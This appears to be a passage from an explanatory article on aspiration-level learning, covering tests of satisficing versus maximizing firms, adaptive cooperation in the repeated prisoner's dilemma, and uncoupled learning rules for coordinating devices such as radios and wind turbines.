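The maximizers reproduced the direction of Greve's results much better than their size. Among the radio stations, the slope was about 3.1 times as steep above the historical aspiration as below it, and 3.9 times as steep for the social aspiration. Among the simulated firms, the ratio was only 1.1 for the historical aspiration (slopes of −11.2 above and −10.0 below) and 1.2 for the social one (−0.97 above and −0.79 below). Even such small differences are statistically significant with more than half a million observations. A defender of Greve could therefore argue that these maximizers do not explain the stations'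 behaviour, although maximizers in a different environment might come closer.

Sakhartov and Folta varied switching costs, risk attitudes, uncertainty and the number of strategies. The negative slopes almost always reappeared, but the two differences in steepness did not always appear together.

Sakhartov and Folta also examined three earlier studies that treated sales targets as aspirations. In two of them, participants managed firms in a marketing game called Markstrat, and the third used data from an American financial services company. When Sakhartov and Folta replaced the sales targets with their simulated firms' expected incomes, they found the same pattern of influences. A sales target may be what managers want to achieve or what they expect to happen.

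In Theresa Lant's 1992 Markstrat study, a model based on aspirations predicted players' targets better than one based on rational expectations. Sakhartov and Folta considered the comparison unfair because Lant's rational players could not revise their expectations after earlier mistakes, and because she analysed two brands separately, although a maximizing player would compare them. The study also predicted targets, not changes in strategy.

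### Tests that compare the two explanations

The two theories make different predictions when an alternative becomes more or less attractive while the firm's own results stay the same. If a firm still earns 10 but learns that another method yields 12, a maximizer switches and a satisficer with an aspiration level of 10 does not. The predictions also differ if the firm's profit falls to 4 but every alternative yields even less, in which case the maximizer stays and the satisficer leaves. To tell the theories apart, a researcher has to estimate what the firm thought it could earn from the alternatives. Sakhartov and Folta proposed three tests that use such estimates.

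The first adds the alternatives to Greve's model. The researcher estimates whether the best alternative offers more than the present strategy and checks whether this predicts change better than aspirations do. For radio stations, Sakhartov and Folta suggested comparing the audiences a station could expect with different formats.

The second fits one model based on aspirations and another based on expected profits, and uses Quang Vuong's method to decide which is closer to the data. This avoids putting aspirations and expectations, which both depend on past performance, into a single model.

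The third checks how much the support for each explanation depends on the researcher's assumptions. For maximizing, the researcher lets firms differ in how much they value wealth and checks whether, on average, they still prefer strategies that offer more wealth. For satisficing, the researcher recalculates the historical aspiration with different weights on the latest result and counts how often all of Greve's predictions hold.

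Sakhartov and Folta tried the tests on maximizers, on satisficers programmed to follow Greve's theory, and on a mixture:

| Test | Only maximizers | Only satisficers | 60% satisficers, 40% maximizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the alternatives to the model | Detects maximizing and rejects Greve's full pattern | Detects only satisficing | Detects satisficing but misses maximizing |
| Compare two separate models | Favours maximizing | Favours satisficing | Favours satisficing |
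| Vary the assumptions | Detects maximizing; Greve's predictions hold for 0 of 14 weights | Finds no maximizing; they hold for 12 of 14 | Detects maximizing; they hold for 11 of 14 |

The first test has a weakness even when every firm maximizes. After Sakhartov and Folta added the alternatives and allowed for lasting differences between firms, firms were still more likely to change when they performed poorly relative to their own past. The slopes were −16.1 above the historical aspiration and −17.5 below it, which Sakhartov and Folta counted as a rejection of Greve's theory because it predicts a steeper slope above. A researcher who tested only whether disappointing results lead to change would still have wrongly concluded that the data supported the theory.

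In the mixed population, the first test also failed to detect the maximizers in 95 per cent of smaller samples of 14,000 observations. Vuong's method identifies the better of the two models, but it doesn't show whether some firms follow the other. The third test did best in the mixed population, though it has no statistical threshold for deciding how many confirmations are enough.

The third test's result for maximizers is hard to reconcile with the first simulation. Maximizers that put a weight of 0.5 on the latest result fitted all of Greve's predictions in the first simulation, but none of the 14 weights in the third test, which ranged from 0 to 0.7, gave the same outcome. Both results can hold only if the 14 weights did not include 0.5, in which case the full resemblance between the simulated firms and Greve's stations depends on one particular weight.

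Real data would also be harder to analyse. Sakhartov and Folta knew exactly how the firms in their simulation formed expectations, but a researcher studying radio stations has to guess what managers thought another format would bring in. Poor guesses make maximizing seem to explain less of the stations' behaviour than it does, and the aspiration variables may then pick up part of its effect.

Sakhartov and Folta did not apply their tests to Greve's data and stressed that their findings do not invalidate earlier research. They also acknowledged that their maximizers rely heavily on past results. Firms that anticipated their rivals' moves, as in Sweeting's model, would rely less on them, and researchers might be less likely to mistake such firms for satisficers.

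Later work on aspirations has often pursued other questions. Dong asks which goals serve firms best, and Luo and Shinkle ask how firms set them. Both start from the behavioural theory of the firm. Researchers could make progress by observing targets directly instead of calculating them from past performance. Managers' annual forecasts record targets that can differ from those the usual formulas produce. But like a sales target in Markstrat, a forecast may describe either what managers would find good enough or simply what they expect.

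## Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two agents both follow a switching rule, one agent's decision to leave changes what the other gets for staying, and the other may then leave as well. Radio stations can affect each other this way, because a station's audience depends partly on what other stations broadcast, and those stations can change format too. A gambler playing a bandit doesn't face this problem, because the arms don't react to the gambler's choices.

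The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. Suppose two flatmates, Ann and Ben, each decide every week whether to do their share of the cleaning. Doing it counts as cooperating, and skipping it counts as defecting.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 each | 0 for Ann, 5 for Ben |
| Ann defects | 5 for Ann, 0 for Ben | 1 each |

Ann gets more by defecting this week whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single week, the only pair of choices from which neither can gain by changing alone. Both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

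Two win-stay lose-shift agents can reach mutual cooperation if their aspiration levels are fixed between 1 and 3. Mutual defection disappoints both, so both switch to cooperating, and the payoff of 3 then satisfies them. If their levels are below 1, mutual defection satisfies them and they keep defecting. If their levels are between 3 and 5, even mutual cooperation disappoints them. Tanabe and Masuda compared five ranges for a fixed level and found that a pair sustains cooperation only if both levels lie between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Ann's and Ben's levels adjust, so their outcome depends on whether those levels end up in that range.

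### Slow adjustment and rare trembles

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, studied two players who remember only their last act, its payoff and their aspiration level H. Each period has four steps:

1. A player whose payoff reaches H repeats the act.
2. A player whose payoff falls short of H switches with a probability that rises with the shortfall. This probability never reaches 1, so even a very disappointed player may repeat the act. Economists call this inertia.
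3. H moves part of the way towards the latest payoff, as the reinforcement learner's does, with a weight of α on the old level.
4. Once in a while, a random shock moves H up or down. This is a tremble.

Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the same rule to bargaining and suggested that trembles might come from, for example, an experience in another part of life or a bad night's sleep. The players don't see each other's payoffs or choices, and they don't need to know they have an opponent.

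Karandikar and colleagues proved that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adjust slowly enough and trembles are rare enough. This makes mutual cooperation the stochastically stable state, even though defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in a single period.

The proof considers the play between trembles separately from the effect of a tremble. Without trembles, the players eventually settle on one pair of acts, and each player's aspiration level approaches their payoff from it. Ann and Ben could settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, or Ann could do all the cleaning and come to expect nothing better than 0. With trembles, the starting point has no effect in the long run. If trembles are very rare, the players spend nearly all their time at one of these resting points and move only after a tremble. The long-run result therefore depends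 on how easily one tremble can take them from each resting point to another.

### From mutual defection to mutual cooperation

Suppose Ann and Ben have been skipping the cleaning for years, so both aspiration levels are 1. Let α be 0.95, and suppose a disappointed player switches with a probability equal to the shortfall, up to 50 per cent. A tremble now raises Ann's level to 1.5.

| Week | Ann | Ben | Payoffs | Ann's H | Ben's H | What happens next |
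|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Ann switches (50% chance) |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 1.48 | 1.00 | Ann switches back (50% chance) |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1.40 | 1.20 | Both switch (8% chance) |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.38 | 1.19 | Both stay |

In week 2, Ben gets 5 without doing anything, which raises his aspiration level to 1.2. When Ann goes back to not cleaning, Ben's payoff returns to 1, which had satisfied him for years but is now below his aspiration level. Both players are now dissatisfied with mutual defection, so both may switch in the same week.

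The players may need several attempts to reach mutual cooperation. In week 3, the chance that neither switches is 48 per cent, and the chance that only one does is 44 per cent. But when one cooperates alone, the other gets another windfall. The two payoffs then add up to 5, which is more than the sum of their aspiration levels, so the levels rise on average. The chance that both keep defecting from week 3 on is less than one in 100,000. Once both cooperate, their levels climb towards 3, and they keep cooperating until the next tremble.

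### Why cooperation is harder to leave

Now suppose both levels have settled at 3 and a tremble raises Ann's to 3.5. She may skip the cleaning, which gets her 5 and leaves Ben with 0. Ben is disappointed and soon stops cleaning too. Both then get 1, far below what they are used to.

Mutual defection can last only if both aspiration levels fall almost to 1 while both players keep defecting despite their disappointment. If the levels start at 3, ten weeks of mutual defection would lower them only to about 2.2, and the chance that both players keep defecting for all ten weeks is about one in a million. Each week, there is a 25 per cent chance that both switch back to cooperation. A single tremble can therefore end mutual defection for good, but it usually interrupts mutual cooperation only briefly.

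Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that such a sequence looks like sophisticated players punishing defection and then forgiving it. Ben, however, has no plan to punish or forgive Ann. He stops cleaning because a payoff of 0 is below his aspiration level, and this ends Ann's advantage.

### Fast adjustment

If aspirations adjust quickly, cooperation is easier to lose and harder to reach. When α is 0.2, a pair that moves from cooperation to mutual defection with both aspiration levels at 3 lowers them to 1.4 after one week and 1.08 after two. The chance that both players go on defecting forever is about 7 per cent, compared with practically zero when α is 0.95.

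The path out of mutual defection fails after week 2 because, unless another tremble intervenes, the players are never both dissatisfied with mutual defection at the same time. When Ann cooperates alone, her level drops from 1.1 to 0.22, so a payoff of 1 satisfies her when she goes back to defecting. Ben's level has jumped to 4.2, so only he is dissatisfied. If he tries cooperating, he becomes the satisfied player and Ann the dissatisfied one. Whoever has just cooperated alone always returns to defecting with a level of at most 1, because even a level of 5 falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1.

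Tanabe and Masuda worked out how slow the adjustment has to be in a related model, where the players react almost deterministically and sometimes choose the wrong act. Suppose Ann cleans once by mistake. Ben gets a windfall, and Ann goes back to defecting. Ben, no longer satisfied with mutual defection, then cooperates alone, which gives Ann a windfall in turn. When both defect again, they both switch to cooperation if both aspiration levels are above the payoff from mutual defection.

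Ben's level is the doubtful one. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The windfall raised Ben's level by (1 − α)(T − P), but after two more weeks only a fraction α² of this rise is left. His own week of cooperating alone has also lowered it by (1 − α)(P − S). His level is therefore still above P if

α² > (P − S) / (T − P)

With the payoffs Tanabe and Masuda used (5, 2 and 0), α must be above about 0.82. For Ann and Ben it must be above 0.5.

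### What inertia adds

Inertia only delayed Ann and Ben's cooperation. Without it, they would have made the same moves with certainty and cooperated in week 4. But players who always react immediately can get caught in a cycle.

Suppose defecting alone pays 5.5 instead of 5. Ann and Ben are cooperating, α is 0.95, and a tremble raises Ben's aspiration level from 3 to 3.2. Without inertia, they repeat the same three-week cycle forever. In the first week both cooperate, which disappoints Ben. In the second he defects alone, which disappoints Ann. In the third both defect, which disappoints both, so they return to cooperation. Ann averages only 1.33 over the cycle, while Ben averages 3.17, which is enough to keep his level above 3, so mutual cooperation disappoints him each time.

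With inertia, they sometimes stay where they are. Two extra weeks of mutual defection lower Ben's level to 2.9, and the next time both cooperate, both are satisfied. Masuda and Nakamura report a similar limit from earlier work by Martin Posch and colleagues, in which players who always react at once and adjust their levels very slowly end up cooperating only if the temptation to defect is not too large. In the example, Ben's average over the cycle exceeds 3 only if the payoff from defecting alone is more than 5.

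Inertia is even more important when players need to coordinate. If two friends hoping to meet go to different cafés and then both switch, they will miss each other again. They will keep switching until they expect nothing better, unless one happens to stay while the other moves.

### When the aspiration level stays fixed during the game

Bendor and colleagues had earlier studied players who learn by a Bush–Mosteller-type rule with a fixed aspiration level. They required each player's level to equal the average payoff the player ends up with, since people would otherwise revise it. This condition alone rules out very little. For example, if Ann aspires to 0, always cleans and always gets 0, her level matches her experience. Bendor and colleagues therefore also required the outcome to survive small trembles, which in this model change a player's inclination towards each act but not the aspiration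 level. Mutual cooperation always meets both conditions.

Mutual defection can also be stable. In *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998) used a simpler test of stability. An outcome is stable if play returns to it after a single small disturbance to one player's inclinations. They found that a fixed pair of acts is stable if it is efficient, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other, or if it is a "protected" Nash equilibrium. In a protected equilibrium, a player who changes alone loses and cannot hurt the other.

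Mutual defection survives one player's experiment. If Ann tries cleaning, she gets 0 and Ben gets 5. Ben is satisfied and keeps defecting, and Ann goes back to defecting. Ben's aspiration level is fixed in this model, so the payoff of 5 doesn't raise it. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, the same experiment raises Ben's aspiration level and makes him dissatisfied with mutual defection afterwards.

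By contrast, when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, one can hurt the other at the usual equilibrium by producing more, so that equilibrium is not protected. Bendor and colleagues found that in this game, and in price competition without capacity limits, the only stable pairs of fixed acts are those with maximal collusion.

In the published version, *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), the players adjust their levels between rounds, each of which consists of many plays. The two kinds of stable outcome are the same, and players can reach each from a range of starting levels. Ann and Ben's history can therefore determine whether they end up cooperating, whereas under the rule of Karandikar and colleagues it eventually stops having an effect.

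### Shared and conflicting interests

Players reach a good outcome more easily when both like the same one best. Amit Pazgal studied such games in *Satisficing leads to cooperation in mutual interests games* (1997) and found that the players almost certainly converge to the outcome that is best for both if their aspiration levels start high enough and the trembles are suitable. The result resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem about the gambler, which also requires a high starting aspiration level.

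Suppose the two friends each get 4 if they meet at the first café, 2 if they meet at the second and 0 if they miss each other. If they start with an aspiration level of 1 and happen to meet at the second café, they keep going there. If they start with an aspiration level of 10, meeting at the second café doesn't satisfy them, and they keep switching until they have also met at the first.

Pazgal's players base their aspirations on the highest payoffs they have experienced. This works for the friends, because both can get 4 at the same time. It would work poorly for Ann and Ben, because once each has defected alone and received 5, neither would be content with 3.

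Napel's bargaining game lies between these two cases, because it has more than one efficient outcome and the players disagree about which is better. One player offers either an equal split, which gives each 2, or an unequal one, which gives the proposer 3 and the other player 1. The other player can reject the unequal offer, and then both get nothing. Napel proved that the players nearly always reach an agreement if trembles are rare and aspirations adjust slowly. How they divide the money depends on what kinds of trembles occur.

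In Napel's simulations, a player did better by being slower to lower their aspirations and more reluctant to switch after a major disappointment. When both players were reluctant, however, breakdowns became more common and the two together earned less. Players also did better if their aspirations trembled more often or by more. An upward tremble makes a player challenge an outcome they like less. A downward tremble while they have their preferred outcome usually goes unnoticed, so the other player doesn't take advantage of it.

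### A new partner every week

Ann loses the gain from defecting because Ben reacts and she meets him again the next week. If she had a different partner every week, Ben's disappointment would affect someone else. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Palomino and Vega-Redondo, 1999) studies a large population of this kind. Everyone has the same aspiration level, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff, and people switch at a higher rate the more dissatisfied they are. If they respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, a constant share of them, always less than half, cooperates in the long run.

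With Ann and Ben's payoffs, fewer than half of the population cooperates in the long run. Let x be the share who cooperate, and let the aspiration level H equal the average payoff, which lies between 1 and 3. The dissatisfied are those who met a defector. A share x(1 − x) of the population cooperated with a defector and got 0, and a share (1 − x)² defected against one and got 1. The people with 0 fall further short of H, so they switch at a higher rate. In the long run, as many people must switch from cooperating to defecting as the other way. The people with 1 must therefore outnumber those with 0, so x must be less than one half.

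If the rate of switching is proportional to the shortfall, x settles at about 31 per cent and the average payoff at 1.84. Individuals keep switching acts, and the average payoff never gets close to the 3 that each would earn if everyone cooperated.

Other models of large populations keep the aspiration level fixed. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) finds that cooperation can change either gradually or abruptly as the level changes. We can see how jumps arise if everyone who is dissatisfied switches with the same probability:

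| Fixed aspiration level | Who is dissatisfied | Long-run share who cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Cooperators who met a defector | 0% |
| Between 1 and 3 | Everyone who met a defector | 50% |
| Between 3 and 5 | Everyone except defectors who met a cooperator | 38% |
| Above 5 | Everyone | 50% |

Raising the aspiration level from just below 1 to just above it increases cooperation from zero to one half. In the last row, half the population cooperates only because nobody is ever satisfied and everyone keeps switching, so the amount of cooperation is not a reliable measure of success.

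*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes "extrinsic" from "intrinsic" rules for changing behaviour in a population and finds a limit on cooperation under purely extrinsic ones. It classifies aspiration-based switching as purely intrinsic, because a player becomes less likely to switch as their own payoff rises.

### Firms that have to earn the average profit

Players who aspire to the population average can also reach full cooperation if partners stay together. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many markets, each with the same two firms in every period. Investors compare each firm with the rest of the economy, so in the long run every firm must aspire to at least the average profit. A firm that earns less tries another strategy, and there is always some chance that it will pick any given one.

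Suppose the firms have Ann and Ben's payoffs, and both firms collude in 10 of 100 markets and defect in the other 90. Average profit is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The firms in the competitive markets earn 1, which is below this average, so they experiment. The colluding firms earn 3 and don't change. Whenever another pair happens to collude, it keeps colluding, and the average rises. Dixon proved that every market eventually colludes if at least one ever does.

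Dixon and Paolo Lupi simulated this process for firms that choose among 21 levels of output. Two colluding firms earn 0.125 each, and two firms at the usual competitive equilibrium earn 1/9 each, or about 0.111. At first, the competitive equilibrium attracted more markets than collusion did, because 1/9 was above the average profit. Once the average passed 1/9, the firms at that equilibrium became dissatisfied and spread out over all the other output levels. Average profit fell sharply as a result, but eventually converged to 0.125.

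In the cloth industry example, competition forced satisficing firms to find the cheapest method. Here similar pressure leads to collusion, because a firm's profit depends on what both firms in its market do. The result also depends on whom the firms compare themselves with. Dixon cites a model by Fernando Vega-Redondo in which firms imitate successful competitors in a single market and end up with perfect competition, because the more aggressive firm always looks more successful, even when its aggression lowers both firms' profits.

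Dixon also described several cases in which collusion does not take over. If every market starts with mutual defection, every firm earns the average and none experiments. Firms that always choose the best reply to their rival's current strategy never try cooperating, although even a little random choice removes this problem. Firms with higher costs than their rivals would earn less than the average even under full collusion, so they must have somewhat lower aspirations for collusion to take over.

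Collusion also fails if a defector and a cooperator together earn more than two colluders. In Dixon's example, colluders earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a firm that defects alone earns 6 while its rival gets 0. In the long run, an eighth of the markets collude, half have one defector, and three eighths have two. The paper swaps the last two shares, but only the order here gives its average profit of 2.125 per firm. Since colluders earn less than that average, they don't keep colluding.

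### How much depends on the parameters

A sceptic could object that Karandikar and colleagues get cooperation by choosing convenient parameters. Their theorem covers only players whose aspiration levels adjust very slowly and tremble very rarely, and such players may take a very long time to reach the long-run outcome. If Ann's and Ben's levels each tremble once in 1,000 weeks on average, and half of the trembles are upward, they would wait about 19 years for the first tremble that could end mutual defection.

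Simulations suggest that neither parameter has to be extreme. Masuda and Nakamura used the payoffs from Ann and Ben's game and found frequent cooperation within 100 rounds, even when the players chose the wrong act 10 per cent of the time. The aspiration level could move by a moderate amount after each payoff. The benefit-to-cost ratio needed for nearly full cooperation changed little as long as the level moved no more than about a quarter of the way each time.

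It mattered more that the players reacted strongly to success and failure and that their aspiration levels did not adjust too slowly. An earlier model with weaker reactions produced much less cooperation. If the aspiration level moved less than 3 per cent of the way each round, 1,000 rounds were not enough to erase the effect of the starting level, and many pairs that started outside the favourable range rarely cooperated.

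In Napel's bargaining simulations, each player's aspiration level trembled once in 20 periods on average and moved a fifth of the way towards each payoff. Negotiations still broke down only 1.5 per cent of the time. Napel acknowledged that a modeller could in principle make any resting point the selected outcome by letting trembles occur at different rates at different points, as James Bergin and Barton Lipman had warned. But the modeller would have to choose a highly implausible pattern of trembles to favour the inefficient outcome.

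The objection is stronger against models with a fixed aspiration level, because the modeller chooses that level directly. *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026) simulates networked firms that can also become inactive. Cooperation and participation are both highest at intermediate aspiration levels. The best range shifts moderately with the weight firms give to payoffs, but the pattern remains.

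The structure of the game matters at least as much as the speed of adjustment:

| Model | Partner | Aspiration level | Long-run result in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karandikar and colleagues | Always the same | Follows own payoffs, with trembles | Both cooperate most of the time |
| Bendor and colleagues | Always the same | Fixed, equal to own average payoff | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
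| Palomino and Vega-Redondo | New each period | Follows a population statistic | Less than half cooperate |
| Dixon | Always the same | At least the economy's average | Everyone cooperates, if any pair ever does |

More players also make cooperation harder. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended the rule to groups in which each member divides a resource between a selfish goal and a shared one. On a scale from 0 (everyone is selfish) to 1 (everyone contributes fully), pairs scored close to 1. With ten members and a moderate number of options, the score approached 0.5. Dissatisfied members chose at random, so a larger group was less likely to reach full cooperation by chance before its members' aspirations fell.

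Random payoffs cause a different problem. If the payoff from mutual cooperation varies around 3, it will sometimes disappoint a player whose aspiration level is 3, just as a good arm sometimes disappoints Börgers and Sarin's learner. *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 2006) reports an experiment in which people also had trouble with noisy payoffs and were much less able to learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

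Natural selection or competition might favour parameters that lead to cooperation. Tanabe and Masuda let both the starting level and the speed of adjustment evolve in a simulated population and found that learning helped an uncooperative population become cooperative under a wide range of conditions. Napel's results offer less support, because slow adjustment gives a player a bargaining advantage, which could bring a population closer to the conditions of the theorem, but frequent trembles are also an advantage and would take it further away.

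Cooperation also depends on the partner's rule. Masuda and Nakamura matched their learner with partners who don't learn. Against a partner who always defects, the learner soon defected too and earned about 1 per round. Against one who always cooperates, it mostly defected and earned more than 4.5. Against a tit-for-tat player, who copies the other player's last move, it cooperated about half the time and earned about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have earned it 3.

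## Designed agents that must coordinate

Whether Ann ends up cooperating depends on Ben's rule as well as her own. An engineer who builds all the players can give them all the same rule. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, give the example of a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it. Engineers lack an accurate model of how the turbines' settings together determine total power, so they cannot calculate the best settings in advance. They can program each turbine to adjust its setting using only its own past settings and payoffs. Game theorists call such a rule completely uncoupled. An aspiration level suits this purpose because a device can compare its own payoff with a threshold without any information about the others.

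### Two radios and one channel

*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) extends the rule of Karandikar and colleagues to any number of devices and acts. As before, a device keeps its act while the payoff reaches its aspiration level H. This level is an average of past payoffs that gives older ones less weight, and rare trembles shift it up or down. If the payoff falls short, the device switches with a probability that grows with the shortfall and picks the new act at random from all the others.

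Suppose two radios share a channel and each sends at low or high power. A message gets through only if its radio uses more power than the other.

| | B uses low power | B uses high power |
|---|---|---|
| A uses low power | 0 each | 8 for A, 9 for B |
| A uses high power | 9 for A, 8 for B | −1 each |

Let H keep 95 per cent of its old value each round (α = 0.95), and let the chance of switching be a tenth of the shortfall, up to 50 per cent. Radio A has long been getting through, so A's level is 9 and B's is 8. A tremble then raises B's level to 8.5.

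| Round | A | B | Payoffs | A's H | B's H | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low | 9, 8 | 9.00 | 8.50 | B switches (5% chance) |
| 2 | High | High | −1, −1 | 9.00 | 8.48 | Neither switches (25% chance) |
| 3 | High | High | −1, −1 | 8.50 | 8.00 | Both switch (25% chance) |
| 4 | Low | Low | 0, 0 | 8.03 | 7.55 | Only B switches (25% chance) |
| 5 | Low | High | 8, 9 | 7.62 | 7.17 | Both stay |

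The three failures bring both levels below 8. From then on, any success satisfies both radios and no failure does. Each failed round has a 50 per cent chance that exactly one radio switches, which lets a message through. The chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand, and even then the levels would be around 5.

Fast adjustment removes this safety margin. With α at 0.2, the levels drop to about 1 after a single collision. Once both radios are at high power, there is a 15 per cent chance that they stay there until the next tremble.

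### Efficient and fair outcomes

The guarantee covers games in which the engineer can mark some outcomes as desirable, such as those in which a message gets through. Chasparis and colleagues call a game a coordination game if it meets three conditions:

- Every device gets at least as much in any desirable outcome as in any other outcome.
- From any other outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, some device can gain by switching alone without hurting the rest.
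- From any undesirable equilibrium, the devices can leave one after another in some order, with each departure pushing those that have left, and the next in line, below their equilibrium payoffs. One dissatisfied device can therefore unsettle all the others.

The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition if mutual cooperation is the target, because a lone defector gets more than a cooperator. Karandikar and colleagues' result for that game therefore needs a separate argument.

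Chasparis and colleagues proved that the share of time spent in desirable outcomes approaches 1 as trembles become rare and adjustment becomes slow. The theorem requires that the trembles be small and that every device strictly prefer the desirable outcomes. It also requires that either every desirable outcome gives each device its highest possible payoff, or the devices' payoffs within any one outcome differ by less than the gap between desirable and undesirable outcomes.

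The radios meet the second version, since their payoffs never differ by more than 1 and the gap is 8. This condition keeps their aspiration levels close together, so both can lie between the payoffs of failure and success at once. If a waiting radio got 3 instead of 8, the payoffs would differ by 6 and the gap would be 3, so the theorem would no longer apply. The engineer therefore has to reward a radio almost as much for waiting as for sending.

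Sharing the channel fairly is a separate problem. If radios A and B are interchangeable, every path that leads to A getting through has an equally likely mirror image that leads to B getting through. Chasparis and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that each of n devices succeeds in 1/n of the rounds in the long run. But the turns can be very long. If each of two radios trembles once in 1,000 rounds and half of the trembles are upward, one radio keeps the channel for at least 1,000 rounds on average.

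Nodes that follow the same rule can form a network. Each node's payoff is 1 for every other node whose information can reach it, minus c for each link it sets up, where c is less than 1. In a ring of three nodes, each gets 2 − c. If the links instead run back and forth between one central node and the other two, the central node sets up two links and gets only 2 − 2c, but it cannot gain by dropping a link, because it would save c and lose 1. Chasparis and colleagues simulated six nodes that could link only to their immediate neighbours, and over 20,000 rounds the nodes came to form the ring almost all the time. The theorem does not cover this game, because a node can do as well in some other networks as in the ring.

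### How stochastic stability works

Greenwald (2012) explains in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* that play with trembles tends to move from one equilibrium to another instead of converging. A proof about these systems therefore has to show where they spend their time.

A system might have two resting points, X and Y, and move in each round from Y to X with probability ε and from X to Y with probability ε². If ε is 0.01, a stay at Y lasts 100 rounds on average and a stay at X lasts 10,000, so the system spends 99 per cent of its time at X. If ε is 0.001, it spends 99.9 per cent of its time there. X is the only stochastically stable state, because Y's share of the time goes to zero as ε does.

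With more resting points, mathematicians use trees. A tree for state X has one arrow out of every other state, and following the arrows always leads to X. A tree's weight is the product of its arrows' probabilities, and the long-run share of X is proportional to the total weight of its trees. If the probabilities are powers of a small number ε, only the exponents matter as ε approaches zero. The exponent of a move is its resistance, and a state is stochastically stable if one of its trees has the lowest total resistance of any state's trees.

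Like Karandikar and colleagues, Chasparis and colleagues compared where a single tremble can lead from each resting point. As adjustment slows, the chance that one tremble leads from a desirable outcome to an undesirable one shrinks to zero, while the chances of moving back towards desirable outcomes stay above a fixed positive level. The share of time spent in undesirable outcomes therefore also shrinks to zero.

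This analysis also repaired an earlier proof. Karandikar and colleagues had assumed a smoothness property that their process lacks, and Chasparis and colleagues proved the long-run result without it.

### Content and discontent devices

Peyton Young proposed a different uncoupled rule in 2009, called trial-and-error learning. According to *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), each player stores a benchmark act, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods. The moods are simply labels for different ways of choosing, and *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) applies them to radios:

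- A content device repeats its benchmark act. Occasionally it tries another and adopts it if the payoff is higher.
- A device becomes hopeful or watchful if its payoff rises or falls when it has not tried anything new. It then waits another round. If the rise lasts, it becomes content with a higher benchmark, and if the fall lasts, it becomes discontent.
- A discontent device tries acts at random. The better the payoff, the more likely it is to accept the act and become content.

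The benchmark payoff works like an aspiration level, but it changes only when the device accepts a new one. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) points out that the two waiting moods help the devices find Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, a device that experiments alone gains nothing and returns to its previous action, so the others' payoffs change only briefly and they keep their benchmarks.

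Young proved that if players experiment rarely enough, they spend nearly all their time at pure equilibria, in which each player sticks to one act. The game must have such an equilibrium and be interdependent, meaning that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule leads to mutual defection.

A later rule by Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao is designed to maximize total payoff instead. Each device has only two moods, content and discontent. Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small number. A content device tries another act with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of devices. If its payoff changes in either direction, it accepts the new payoff u with probability ε^(1−u) and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent device chooses an act at random and accepts the resulting payoff according to the same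 formula.

In a prisoner's dilemma from Shah and Marden, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the other player gets nothing. With ε at 0.01, two discontent players who cooperate both accept the result with probability 0.01^0.5 × 0.01^0.5, or 1 per cent. The chance is 0.4 per cent if only one defects and 0.06 per cent if both do. Once both players are content, all of these outcomes are about equally hard to leave, since leaving takes one experiment. Mutual cooperation, which has the highest total payoff, is the easiest outcome to enter and is therefore the stochastically stable one.

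Shah and Marden found that a single device that breaks this rule can undo the result. If one device always acts at random, all the others are discontent in the long run and also choose at random. If one player always cooperates, the other learns to defect. A selfish owner can also follow the rule but feed it false payoffs. For instance, a player who reports 0.8 as 0.9 and 0.5 as 0.02 makes the outcome in which only they defect appear to have the highest total payoff. Shah and Marden proved that for any completely uncoupled rule that always maximizes total payoffs, there is a game in which some player has a reason to deviate. The guarantee is therefore more reliable for turbines with a single owner than for phones with many owners.

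### Noisy payoffs

Even when every device follows the rule, errors in measuring payoffs can cause similar trouble. A content device stays content only if its measured payoff exactly equals its benchmark, so an error in the third decimal place can make it discontent.

Aspiration levels are less brittle, but they have the same weakness. Suppose each radio's measured payoff is off by up to 0.2 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. H settles near the true payoff, so about half of all measurements fall below H. The chance of switching then averages 0.5 per cent a round, so each radio abandons a good arrangement about once in 200 rounds, far more often than trembles would cause. A tolerance like the phone customer's would prevent these switches, but the radio would then ignore real losses of the same size.

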